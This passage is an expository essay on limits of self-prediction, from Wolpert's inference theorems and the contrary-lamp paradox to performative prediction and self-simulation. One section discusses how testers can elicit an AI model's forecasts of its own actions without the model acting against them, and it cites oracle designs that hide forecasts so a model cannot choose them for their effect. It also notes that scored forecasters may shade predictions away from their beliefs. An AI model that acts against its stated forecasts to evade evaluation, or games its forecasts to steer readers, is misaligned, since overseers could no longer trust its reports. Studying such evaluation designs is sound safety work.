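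Wolpert finds it intriguing that the limit of 1/4 applies to a product, "exactly like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle", but the likeness is only formal. Heisenberg's principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum, and that minimum depends on a constant of nature. Wolpert's result sets a maximum for the product of two devices' accuracies, and the number comes from counting the cases in which their questions conflict. He acknowledges that his theory has no measure of distance or time, so a counterpart of Heisenberg's principle cannot even be formulated in it.

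Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, derive a closer analogue from a particular physical theory. Their observer is a set of classical particles that obey deterministic laws. It learns about another system by interacting with it, and its own physical state is its record of what it has learned. If the observer's record covers its entire state, but it has only partial information about the initial state of its apparatus, it can learn at most half of the other system's variables. This limit depends on which interactions the model's laws allow, whereas Wolpert's results hold whatever the laws are. Gonda and colleagues also find that observers generally face tighter limits when predicting than when learning about the past. Wolpert's definition of inference cannot show this difference, because it ignores timing.

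### From inference to knowledge

A device can weakly infer a quantity by only ever denying things, which falls well short of knowledge. Wolpert therefore defines a stricter notion, *physical knowledge*. In his example, Bob knows that the sky over Greenwich is blue if three conditions hold:

1. For each colour, Bob has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is the sky that colour?", whatever colour the sky is.
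2. When the sky is blue and he uses his setup for "is it blue?", he answers yes.
3. When the sky is blue and he uses his setup for any other colour, he answers no.

The first condition is weak inference. It covers histories in which the sky is grey. Bob cannot tell in advance that the sky will be blue, so a method that worked only under blue skies would be no use to him.

The universe with three histories, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows what the extra conditions add. Its device weakly inferred a target that was 1 in *a* and *b* and 2 in *c*. The device also knows that the target is 1 when it is, because it correctly answers yes to "is it 1?" in *a* and no to "is it 2?" in *b*. But it can never know that the target is 2, because its only reliable setup for "is it 2?" occurs in *b*, where the answer is no.

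Physical knowledge also avoids an old problem in formal theories of knowledge. In the standard models, which the game theorist Robert Aumann pioneered, an agent knows something if it is true in every history the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows. As Wolpert points out, anyone told the product of two huge primes would automatically know the two primes. Under his definition, each fact needs its own reliable setup. For instance, a thermometer that detects only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees gives the same "no" at five degrees as at minus five. It may know that the temperature is ten degrees without physically knowing that the temperature is above freezing, although a person who reads it can easily work that out.

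Physical knowledge requires weak inference, so it has at least the same limits. No device ever knows its own current answer, and of any two distinguishable devices, at least one never knows the other's.

### Knowing that one knows

In logic, *positive introspection* is the rule that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Wolpert proves that physical knowledge obeys this rule. For example, Bob counts as knowing that the sky is blue in exactly those histories where the sky is blue and he is in one of his reliable setups for finding out. In any of those setups, "is the sky blue?" and "do I know that the sky is blue?" have the same correct answer, so a setup that works for one question works for the other.

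The proof needs a small repair because Wolpert's definition also counts histories in which Bob is in a reliable setup but the sky is not blue, and the two questions then have different answers. Excluding those histories fixes the proof and is reasonable anyway, since nobody can know something false.

This is a very thin kind of self-knowledge. Bob does not have to examine his own mind, because his answer to the second question is just his answer to the first. It is therefore not introspection in the sense of a report that depends on one's internal states. It also doesn't conflict with the theorem that no device knows its own answer, because the event Bob knows about depends on the sky and his setup.

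Other questions about oneself may be impossible even to ask. Wolpert defines a *self-aware device* as one with an additional function that specifies which question it takes itself to be answering. Suppose such a device can consider ten questions and answer yes or no to each. There are then twenty combinations of question and answer. To find out which combination it is in, the device would need twenty questions, such as "am I considering question seven and answering no?", but it has only ten. The same argument applies to any self-aware device with a finite list of questions, and it also shows that no two such devices can each ask everything about what the other is asking and answering.

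### Knowing that one does not know

*Negative introspection* is the rule that someone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Watson breaks this rule in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*. If a dog barks in the night, both he and Sherlock Holmes realise that there has been an intruder. If the dog is silent, Holmes realises that there has been none, but Watson draws no conclusion. Watson then doesn't know of any intruder, but he can't rule out that there was one, and in that case he would know it. He therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know.

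Wolpert found no clear way to state this rule for physical knowledge. Stating it would require a yes-or-no quantity that is "yes" in exactly those histories in which the device does not know that the event happened, which is different from knowing that it did not happen. His 2007 paper describes a related difficulty. A device can infer only quantities that vary from one history to the next, but whether a device can infer something depends on all the histories together, so it does not vary. Wolpert suggests picking out a subset of histories in which the inference works, to turn "this device infers that quantity" into something another device could infer.

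Modica and Rustichini (1999) explain that negative introspection holds in models where an agent's information sorts the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, so Wolpert also goes too far in writing that it cannot hold in the standard models. Holmes's information sorts nights this way, because he can tell a night with an intruder from a night without one. On a silent night he doesn't know of an intruder, and he knows that he doesn't. The difficulty therefore comes from Wolpert's definition and is not a general limit on knowledge.

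### Which limits apply to average accuracy

Only two of Wolpert's limits cap average accuracy as well as ruling out guaranteed correctness. A device's accuracy about its own current answer is always 0, and two devices with independent, evenly split setups cannot both be right about each other more than 75% of the time. The general form of the second demon theorem rules out only a guarantee. The limits on physical knowledge also concern guarantees, because physical knowledge is defined to require setups that never give a wrong answer. Wolpert leaves to future work a version of physical knowledge that allows errors.

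## Predictions that influence what they predict

Wolpert's theorems apply even to a device that never reveals its answers. But many forecasts reach the people or machines they are about, and some change what happens. A published poll can bring out voters who would have stayed at home, and a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

Philosophers call the extreme case the *paradox of predictability*. Suppose a predictor knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its complete state at some past moment, and never miscalculates. It must announce whether the counterpredictive lamp, which does the opposite of any forecast it receives, will be on at noon. The laws and the past fix what the lamp will do, so it seems the predictor could work it out, yet whatever it announces will be wrong. Philosophers agree that no actual contradiction would occur, because the predictor would make a false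 forecast or none at all, or the lamp would break. The dispute is about why the predictor has to fail when it seems to have everything it needs.

### The early debate

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics, no machine can predict all of its own future states. One of his arguments, which drew on Gödel, was that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. This argument is weak because the machine could have a rule never to consider such questions, and could then predict that it would not answer them.

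The brain researcher Donald MacKay moved the discussion to human choice in 1960. If a scientist knew the complete state of your brain, they could work out what you would choose. But believing the forecast would change your brain, so it would no longer match the state the forecast was based on. The scientist might find another forecast that allowed for this change and would be true if you believed it. That forecast need not be true if you rejected it, however, so MacKay concluded that rejecting it would not be a mistake.

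Wolpert objects that adaptive control refutes MacKay's argument as a general claim about systems that receive predictions of their own behaviour. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller keeps adjusting to the system it steers. A car's cruise control, for example, might forecast the car's speed five seconds ahead and change the throttle until the forecast is 100 km/h. The forecast comes true because it influences the car's behaviour. MacKay's narrower point about belief still holds, since you have no independent reason to accept a forecast that is true only if you accept it.

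In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the predictor doesn't have to announce its forecast. The contrary agent has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it works out the forecast and does the opposite. David Lewis and his co-author Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. To forecast what the agent will do, the predictor has to work out the agent's calculation, and the agent has to work out the predictor's. If each needs one second more than the other uses, no amount of time is enough for both to finish. One of them may finish and succeed, but Scriven had not shown that it would be the agent.

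As Ismael points out, being faster doesn't help a predictor that must announce its forecast. The lamp reacts after the announcement, so the forecast is still wrong.

### Why the predictor fails

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the puzzle in 2010 by distinguishing external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor, like Laplace's, makes forecasts that are not events in the universe. It can correctly predict both the embedded predictor's announcement and the lamp's response. The embedded predictor's announcement is itself an event determined by the laws, and nothing guarantees that it will match what the lamp does.

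The embedded predictor may even know what will happen. Suppose it always announces "off" when it cannot find a forecast that would stay true once announced. It can then work out that the lamp will be on, but announcing this would make it false.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst agrees that the puzzle arises only if the forecast is a physical event, but argues that this doesn't explain why the predictor fails. Being inside the universe isn't enough to make it fail either. An embedded predictor that locks its forecast in a drawer may do as well as an external one, provided the forecast can't reach the lamp some other way.

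Ismael offers a deeper reason. Determinism means that the *total* state of the universe fixes the future, and no part of the universe can have complete information about that state. In Newton's physics, a list of every object anyone has found can't rule out another, such as an unseen comet, that will disturb the lamp. The gap is easier to see in relativity. If a predictor predicts at noon what the lamp will do at 12:01, a flash that occurs ten million kilometres away at noon can reach the lamp in about 33 seconds, but no sign of it can have reached the predictor by noon.

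This shows that determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the universe, but it does not explain the lamp very well. People predict ordinary lamps without surveying the universe, and they could predict this one too if they kept the forecast to themselves. Revealing the forecast takes no information away from them. Ismael recognises this and adds, as the second part of the solution, that the forecast is itself one of the causes of the event.

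Dorst's main objection is that a predictor could guess the total state. It might collect many facts about the past, assume the list is complete and happen to be right. It would then have the correct total state without knowing that it was correct, and its forecast would still fail. Dorst also imagines a universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the grid had labelled edges, an inhabitant could seemingly learn the state of every cell.

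Dorst concludes that the predictor must be wrong about the laws. On the *Humean* view, laws only summarise everything that ever happens. That includes the predictor's guess and the lamp's response, so both help determine whether the guess was right. But Dorst acknowledges that this explanation works only if facts about the future do not yet exist, a view that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

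Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem instead, which seems to deal with the lucky guesser more simply. Even if the predictor has guessed both the laws and the past state correctly, it still has to calculate what the lamp will do, and that depends on the result of the calculation. If it simulates the whole universe, it must also simulate itself running the simulation, so it never finishes. If it finds a shortcut and announces an answer, the answer is wrong.

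Dorst sets aside computational explanations because the future of many possible universes is computable. But the output of the program `contrary` is also computable, though not by the predictor that `contrary` consults. So the predictor can be right about the past, and we don't need a new theory of laws to explain why its forecast is wrong.

Turing's theorem on the halting problem limits ordinary computers, but the diagonal argument it shares with the lamp works against any predictor, however powerful. Ismael makes a similar point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people feel free. Even someone who could solve the halting problem could simulate their own decision and then do the opposite.

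### Ignorance and interference

In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) develops the second part of her solution, which concerns an effect she calls *interference*. A detective who suspects the husband on Monday and the butler on Tuesday is ignorant of something already settled. A patient deciding whether to have a risky operation also keeps changing her mind about whether she will have it. But whether she will have it depends on her deliberation, so she cannot find out first and deliberate afterwards.

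Ismael gives a similar example from chess. A program can calculate how a game between two other programs will go, even if one is its exact copy. But when it tries to calculate its own game, it has to predict its own next move, which depends on what it decides. Any move it decides on will make the forecast "I will decide on this move" true.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller had objected that this shows only that a process of deliberation cannot predict its own result except by deciding, while other processes can. Ismael agrees, as long as their predictions don't reach the decision. She adds that her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and that she often predicts her own behavior. She still maintains that the future is open in a sense beyond our not knowing it. Whether or not she is right about that, the limit on prediction is narrow, because it applies only when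 the prediction reaches the decision.

### When an announced forecast can be true

Most people are less contrary than the lamp. Suppose a ferry company publishes a forecast of the share *p* of its season-ticket holders who will travel on Saturday. They dislike crowds, so the more the company predicts, the fewer come. Let the share that actually travels be *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*:

| Announced share | Share that travels |
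|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

The forecast is correct if *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5625. This is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after everybody has reacted to it.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about social forecasts in general, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that under quite mild conditions there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. For a single percentage, such as a candidate's share of the vote, it is enough that the result changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. At a forecast of 0% the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

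The proof shows that a true forecast exists, but the company still has to find it. If it knows *f*, it can solve the equation. If it doesn't, it could publish last week's result as this week's forecast. Starting from a forecast of 90%, the results would be 36%, 68.4%, 49.0% and 60.6%, and they would approach 56.25%, because each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before. If each extra point in the forecast kept away more than one point of passengers, the errors would grow, even though a true forecast still existed.

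With 1,000 ticket holders, the fixed point would be 562.5 passengers, which is not a whole number. If we round the turnout to the nearest person, an announcement of 562 brings 563 people, and an announcement of 563 brings 562. No announcement is exactly right, but these two are off by only one passenger.

A sudden reaction can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose that everybody travels if the forecast is below 50% and nobody travels if it is 50% or more. The share of people who travel then drops from 100% to 0% when the forecast reaches 50%. It never equals the forecast, so there is no fixed point. The lamp behaves the same way, but with only two possible forecasts.

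Other reactions have more than one fixed point. If customers withdraw their money whenever they expect a bank to fail, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" may come true if announced. The forecaster can be perfectly accurate either way, so it can't choose between them on accuracy alone, yet its choice decides whether the bank fails.

### Randomised forecasts

A forecaster facing a threshold contrarian can still meet a weaker standard, called *calibration*. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. But no fixed forecasting method can guarantee calibration against an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, because it then rains after every low forecast and never after a high one.

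Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can be approximately calibrated in the long run, whatever outcomes an opponent chooses. In a simple version of the method, the forecaster chooses from a grid of possible chances of rain, such as 0%, 1% and 2%, and records how often it rains after each forecast. If one of them has been about right so far, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained more often than predicted after the lower one and less often than predicted after the higher one. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds set so that, on average, neither rain nor dry weather makes the overall record worse, apart from a small error due to the grid.

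The proof requires that the opponent choose the day's weather before seeing which number came up. The opponent may know the method, all the past forecasts and even today's odds. But if it also sees today's number before it acts, it can respond as before, and the randomness is useless. (Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, deals with some paradoxical sentences in a similar way.)

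Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Against the contrarian, they may settle close to 50%, which doesn't help anyone predict what will happen on a particular day.

### Rewarding a forecaster that changes the outcome

Developers usually train a prediction system on past data and reward it for accuracy. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when the system's predictions change the data. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. They prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The ferry company's weekly forecasts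 are a small example, with a response strength of 0.6.

A stable model need not be the one with the smallest error. Suppose we score the ferry forecast against each ticket holder separately, by squaring the difference between *p* and 1 if the person travels, or between *p* and 0 if not. With a forecast of *p*, the average error is

> *f*(*p*) × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*)) × *p*² = 0.9 − 2.4*p* + 2.2*p*²

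This is smallest at *p* ≈ 0.545, where about 57.3% of people travel. The true forecast, 56.25%, gets a slightly worse score. The company brings in more passengers by announcing a little less than the true forecast, which moves the share further from 50% and makes each person easier to predict. If the forecast had no influence, the same scoring method would always reward honesty.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, they could design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a fixed point. They proved that this is impossible when there are more than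 two outcomes.

### A predictor with a deadline

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) design a laboratory version of the contrary lamp in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*. Their predictor is a program that reads a complete written description of an experiment and must forecast its result by a deadline. They prove that such a predictor fails on at least one experiment in any class where the controller can, during a single run of the experiment, execute the predictor and use its forecast to choose a setting that affects the result.

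The construction has four steps:

1. Kleene's recursion theorem gives the controller a full description of the experiment it is running.
2. The controller runs the predictor on this description and has the forecast, 0 or 1, by the deadline.
3. It sets the result to the opposite value.
4. It runs its own calculation backwards to clear its working memory, which leaves only the result for the final measurement.

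Without the deadline, the predictor could avoid being wrong by never answering. The controller doesn't need unrealistic resources, because its core program is at most a fixed amount longer than the predictor's. If the predictor's running time grows only as a power of its length, so does the running time of the whole experiment.

For the hardware, Wani and colleagues propose an interferometer, a device that splits the path of a single photon (a particle of light) in two and then recombines the paths. A component on one path can shift the light wave by half a cycle, which changes which of two detectors the photon reaches. The predictor forecasts the detector, and the controller chooses the setting that sends the photon to the other one.

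The photon has to travel through a delay line long enough that it doesn't reach the adjustable component before the controller has finished. This requires roughly 200 metres of optical fibre if the controller takes a microsecond, and 200,000 kilometres if it takes a second.

Imperfect equipment would sometimes send the photon to the wrong detector, making the forecast right by accident. Wani and colleagues give a formula for the upper limit on how often this would happen. With interference at 98% of its ideal strength, a typical phase error of 0.1 radians and very little background light, the limit is about 1.25% of the runs that count. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has performed the experiment.

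As Wani and colleagues say, the obstacle comes from self-reference and classical equipment could produce it too, so the experiment would not reveal anything new about quantum physics. The cheap lamp illustrates the same logical point. Their paper mainly adds the deadline, cost estimates and a precise account of which connections the argument needs.

Random forecasts don't help here. If the predictor tosses a coin, the controller sees the result before acting and does the opposite. Foster and Vohra's method has to exclude this situation. Wani and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the worst case, so a predictor that fails on the specially built experiment may be highly accurate on almost all others.

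### Blocking the path from forecast to action

Their remedy is a *Gödel-safe architecture*, in which an analysis of the current experiment cannot influence any setting that affects that experiment's result. The system may record the analysis, use it in an audit or apply it to later runs. It may also use ordinary feedback from its sensors during the run.

For instance, quantum computers need constant error correction. A program called a decoder reads measurements and issues instructions to correct errors. Wani and colleagues find that existing decoders already satisfy the condition, because they work from the measurements and do not examine their own instructions. A future decoder might save a few nanoseconds by inspecting its queue of pending instructions and adjusting its timing. A Gödel-safe design would forbid this, so engineers would have to plan for the slowest case.

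Wani and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the rule, including separate memories for instructions and data, software restrictions, and wiring that keeps the predictor's output away from the controls. Separate memories don't seem sufficient on their own, because a quine can reproduce its own text without reading the stored copy, and a controller could build a description of itself the same way. Blocking the predictor's output is more promising, but the block has to cover any copy of the predictor that the controller could run. Otherwise the controller could work out the forecast itself, as Scriven's agent does.

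The remedy removes one obstacle to perfect prediction, but the forecast could still be wrong because of noise, missing information or too little time.

### Asking an AI what it will do

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) briefly discusses a man, Bob, who forecasts his own behaviour accurately but tends to defy any forecast he settles on. An AI system could in principle be in Bob's position, since it makes both the forecast and the decision. Whether this matters depends on how someone asks the question.

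Suppose a user asks a language model whether it would delete a certain file and then, in the same conversation, gives it the task. The model's forecast is now part of the text it reads when it acts. If the model always did the opposite of what it forecast, no forecast could be right. If it tried to be consistent, whichever forecast it wrote, "I will keep the file" or "I will delete it", might come true because the model had written it. Its forecasts would then be very accurate, but they would not show what the model would have done if nobody had asked.

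A tester can avoid both problems by asking for the forecast in one conversation, storing it where the model cannot read it, and giving the task in a fresh conversation. The same model can make the forecast and do the task, because the paradox depends on the forecast being able to influence the decision. However, the model might work out during the task what it would have forecast and act against it, so the tester would also have to prevent that, or at least check for it.

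People who read a forecast can also make it false. If an AI agent predicts that it will delete a customer database, its operator will presumably take away its access, and the database will survive. The forecast was useful, but scoring it against the outcome would count it as an error. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed hiding occasional forecasts, chosen at random, from everyone until the outcome is known, and rewarding the system for accuracy only on those occasions. The system then has no incentive to choose a forecast for its effect on readers. For a dangerous action, the hidden trials would have to take place in a simulation or a sealed test environment, where nobody needs to step in.

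## The memory and time needed to model oneself

The contradiction disappears if a system's forecast of a decision cannot influence that decision. But the system still needs enough memory to store a description of itself and enough time to work out what that description implies.

### Why a full record doesn't fit inside

A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states. If it uses *k* of those bits to record the state of the whole machine, the record has only 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so some states must share a record when *k* is less than *n*. For example, a machine with three bits of memory and a two-bit record has eight states but only four possible records. A record that takes up the entire memory is trivially complete, because it is simply the machine's state, but it leaves no memory for anything that could read it.

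The argument counts only the states the machine can be in. If the second half of a memory always duplicates the first, half of the bits are enough to identify the whole state. Similarly, a laptop whose memory is mostly blank could store a compressed snapshot of its state a moment earlier.

A description of the machine's program is much easier to store than a record of its state. The program may be short, and it stays the same while the state changes. A one-megabyte program on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold its own complete text, as a quine does, and leave nearly all the memory free.

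A language model's weights are fixed, like a program, but there are a great many of them. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each come to 128 billion bits. If the model can read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and each is one of about 130,000 possible tokens, it can take in about 17 million bits, or one part in 7,500 of its own weights. This obstacle is practical, since a model with access to the file of weights could read it in pieces.

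### Breuer's theorem on measuring oneself

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, reached a similar conclusion without counting bits. He proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

The proof assumes that the observer is only part of the system, that at least two states of the whole system leave the observer in exactly the same state, and that the observer's result is part of the observer's own state. For example, an astronaut who measures everything in her spacecraft, including herself, stores the result in her brain or her notebook. If two states of the spacecraft differ only outside her and her notebook, the result is the same in both, so she cannot use it to tell which state the spacecraft is in.

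Counting states alone would not prove this for classical physics, where a position can have infinitely many decimal places. Alternating the digits of two such numbers merges them into one, so a part of a system can have as many possible states as the whole. Breuer's theorem requires only two states that look identical from the inside. It would not apply if every difference in the system showed up in the observer, as in the mirrored memory.

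The words "all" and "present" also limit the result. The observer may be able to identify some states exactly, or to determine a past state of the system. An observer outside the system may be able to distinguish every state. One corollary is that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

Aerts proved a related result about an observer's reliability in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*. Suppose an observer wants to know whether he always observes some property correctly. He could ask a perfect observer, but he would then have to observe the answer and know whether he had observed it correctly. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe all of his own actual properties.

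### Why a program can't finish simulating its whole run

A program that tries to predict itself by simulation also runs out of time. Suppose it simulates its whole run step by step, including the prediction, and the run takes *T* steps. Simulating *T* steps takes at least *T* steps, and reporting the result takes some more, say *c*. *T* would then have to be at least *T* + *c*, which is impossible for any finite number. The program would start simulations within simulations without end.

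The trouble comes from using simulation, since a program with a shortcut can predict its whole run. For instance, a program can print "I will now print ten lines" and then do so. Its author knew how long the loop was and didn't need to simulate it. If a shortcut let a program predict its whole run in half as many steps, the equation would be *T* = *T*/2 + *c*. With *c* = 100, the run would take 200 steps.

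### Lloyd's limit on shortcuts

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved a limit on what such shortcuts can do. His "deciders" include people, a dog choosing whether to fight or flee, and a phone's operating system. He models each as a Turing machine that answers yes or no to a question, within a time limit *T* that depends on the combined length of the question and the decider's description. If the decider hasn't answered by then, this counts as no. The theorem is:

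> No single method can work out what every decider answers to every question within the limit *T*, and always finish within *T* itself.

The proof is another diagonal argument:

1. Suppose there were such a method, *f*. Given a decider *d* and a question *k*, it finds *d*'s answer within *T*.
2. Build a decider *g* that takes any description *k*, uses *f* to find what the decider with that description answers when the question is *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
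3. Since *f* finishes within *T*, so does *g*.
4. Now give *g* its own description as the question. The method *f* must return *g*'s answer, but *g* answers the opposite of whatever *f* returns.

In step 3, *g* also needs a few computational steps to copy its input and reverse the answer. Lloyd's sketch omits these, so strictly it rules out only methods that leave enough time for them.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this construction in 1965 to prove the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. Lloyd applied their argument to predicting decisions.

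He notes that a computer can work out *g*'s contrary answer in about *T*² steps. A faster simulation method, which Stearns and Fred Hennie published in 1966, takes about *T* log *T*. If the limit is a million steps, that is roughly 20 million, times some constant. Predicting a decision by simulation therefore need not take vastly longer than making it.

Lloyd's conclusions go further than his proof. He writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do "on average", and that a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate her decision than to make it. The proof shows only that any method that works for every decider must sometimes exceed the time limit. It doesn't show that any particular person is hard to predict. In Lloyd's own example, he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible,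 but his wife knew all along that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

The "Turing test" of the title is a list of four questions for deciders to ask themselves. The last is "Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?" Lloyd writes that a decider who can reason about and simulate itself is lying if it answers yes. That accusation would be fair if the question were about all its decisions, but such a decider might well predict most of them.

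The theorem is also about the number of computational steps, not the seconds they take. So, as Lloyd points out, a computer that simulated a brain faster than the brain ran could output a person's decision before the person reached it.

### Processes that may have no shortcut

The decider that defeats a general method is built to do so. *Computational irreducibility*, a term that the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s, concerns individual processes that nobody designed to resist prediction. A process is irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than going through all its steps.

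Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule fixes each new row from the one above. Under one rule, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. If the first row has a single black cell, you can find the colour of a cell in the millionth row without working out the earlier rows, by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, each about 20 digits long. Rule 30 also depends on the cell directly above, and its middle column looks random. Wolfram conjectured that finding the *n*th cell in this column takes at least about *n* steps, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

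The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems have no fast solution. The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture, as is Wolfram's broader claim that irreducible processes are common in nature. None of this shows that the behaviour of a brain or a language model is irreducible. Forecasters also rarely need every detail. Whether a model will refuse a request may be much easier to predict than the exact words of its refusal.

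### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer can simulate the universe it is in, although the regress seems to rule this out, if the simulation may finish after the moment being simulated. The proof assumes that the universe's laws are deterministic and computable, and that the computer can run any program and add memory whenever it needs more.

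Wolpert proves that for any length of time (an hour, for example), there is a program that eventually stops and outputs the exact state of the whole universe at the end of that time, including the state of the computer running it. The same program works whatever state the surroundings start in. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can use its own description.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how little this may involve:

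1. The computer receives a full description of its surroundings at the start.
2. For the next hour, it does nothing but count.
3. At the end of the hour its own state is easy to write down, because its memory contains only the original description, the length of the hour and the finished count.
4. It then calculates, from the original description, what state the surroundings were in at the end of the hour, and adds this to its memory.

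The computer's memory now describes the whole universe as it was when the counting stopped. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. He also discusses people who simulate themselves running a simulation, and so on without end, and asks which of the copies would be "us". The counting program meets his definition of self-simulation without any of these nested copies, because at the end of the hour the computer hasn't yet begun to simulate anything.

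The delay is unavoidable. If the computer had finished by the end of the hour, its memory at that moment would contain a full description of itself plus a description of the surroundings. This is impossible because the memory's contents would have to be longer than they are. The proof assumes that the surroundings have at least two possible states. Wolpert leaves open how long the delay has to be.

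This result is compatible with Wolpert's earlier theorem that no device can infer its own conclusion. In the simplest case, the theorem concerns the answer the device is giving now, whereas the simulation reports a state that the computer has already left. But the theorem also applies to questions about the past. Suppose somebody asks the computer, "At the end of that hour, was the universe in a state that would lead you to answer no to this question?" Both yes and no would be wrong, as with Laplace's question about noon.

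Both results can hold because the computer can print the full state and still fail to answer this question about it. To find out what the state leads to, the computer would have to predict the rest of its own calculation, including its answer. Weak inference has the same gap, because a device that can weakly infer one fact can't necessarily infer another.

The self-simulation also depends on the extra memory. With a fixed memory, the computer could output an earlier state of the universe only if a description of that state were short enough to fit in that memory.

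### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the recursion theorem to ask when an AI system could keep improving itself without help. They start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

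Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar threshold, which they call the introspection threshold. By "introspection" they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operations and the changes it might make to them, which is closer to self-prediction than to reporting internal states.

In the mathematical part of their argument, they construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated computer, where it can examine possible changes. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. They also prove that, in their formal setting, a program that can modify itself completely must contain both a working part and a description of that part.

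The step from these programs to language models is an analogy. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They judge that current models fall below it, but write that this does not follow from the recursion theorem alone. They have no measure of a model's complexity, so they describe the threshold by what a system can do.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that self-improvement tends to stall. In studies from 2023 and 2024, models that repeatedly revised their own answers without outside feedback soon stopped improving, and sometimes got worse. A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't tell which answers were better, and a complete description of their own weights wouldn't necessarily have helped. Zhang and colleagues also cite *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety, but they acknowledge that this would affect even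 a system with a perfect model of itself.

A system can also improve without simulating itself, for example by making random changes to its code, testing each one and keeping those that raise its score. Zhang and colleagues would treat the test as outside help, so their threshold seems to concern how independent the improvement is rather than whether it can happen.

### Whether an agent can compute its own prediction horizon

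Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an AI agent cannot, in general, work out how far ahead it can predict. The argument combines Gödel's incompleteness theorems with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. In a chaotic system, an initial error of ε grows to about *C*ε*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> after time *t*, where *C* and λ are constants that depend on the system. If the largest acceptable error is δ, the forecast is useful until about

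> *T* = (1/λ) × ln(δ/(*C*ε))

Suppose λ is 1 per day, *C* is 1 and the initial error is a thousandth of the acceptable error. The forecast then lasts about 6.9 days. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately adds only about 2.3 days.

This part is standard mathematics, and it lets an agent that knows the constants estimate its own horizon. Ganguly's new claim is that no consistent reasoning system can compute the horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. He sketches a proof, arguing that the agent would have to solve something like the halting problem, but he does not show how to turn a halting question into one about a prediction horizon.

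There is also reason to doubt that this can be done under Ganguly's assumptions. A program may run forever, but he assumes that the error keeps growing exponentially, so it must eventually pass any limit. If the agent has an exact program for the environment, and the possible starting states are bounded, it can compare its forecasts with increasingly precise calculations until the error becomes too large. The search must end, though the agent may be unable to settle cases in which the error exactly equals the limit.

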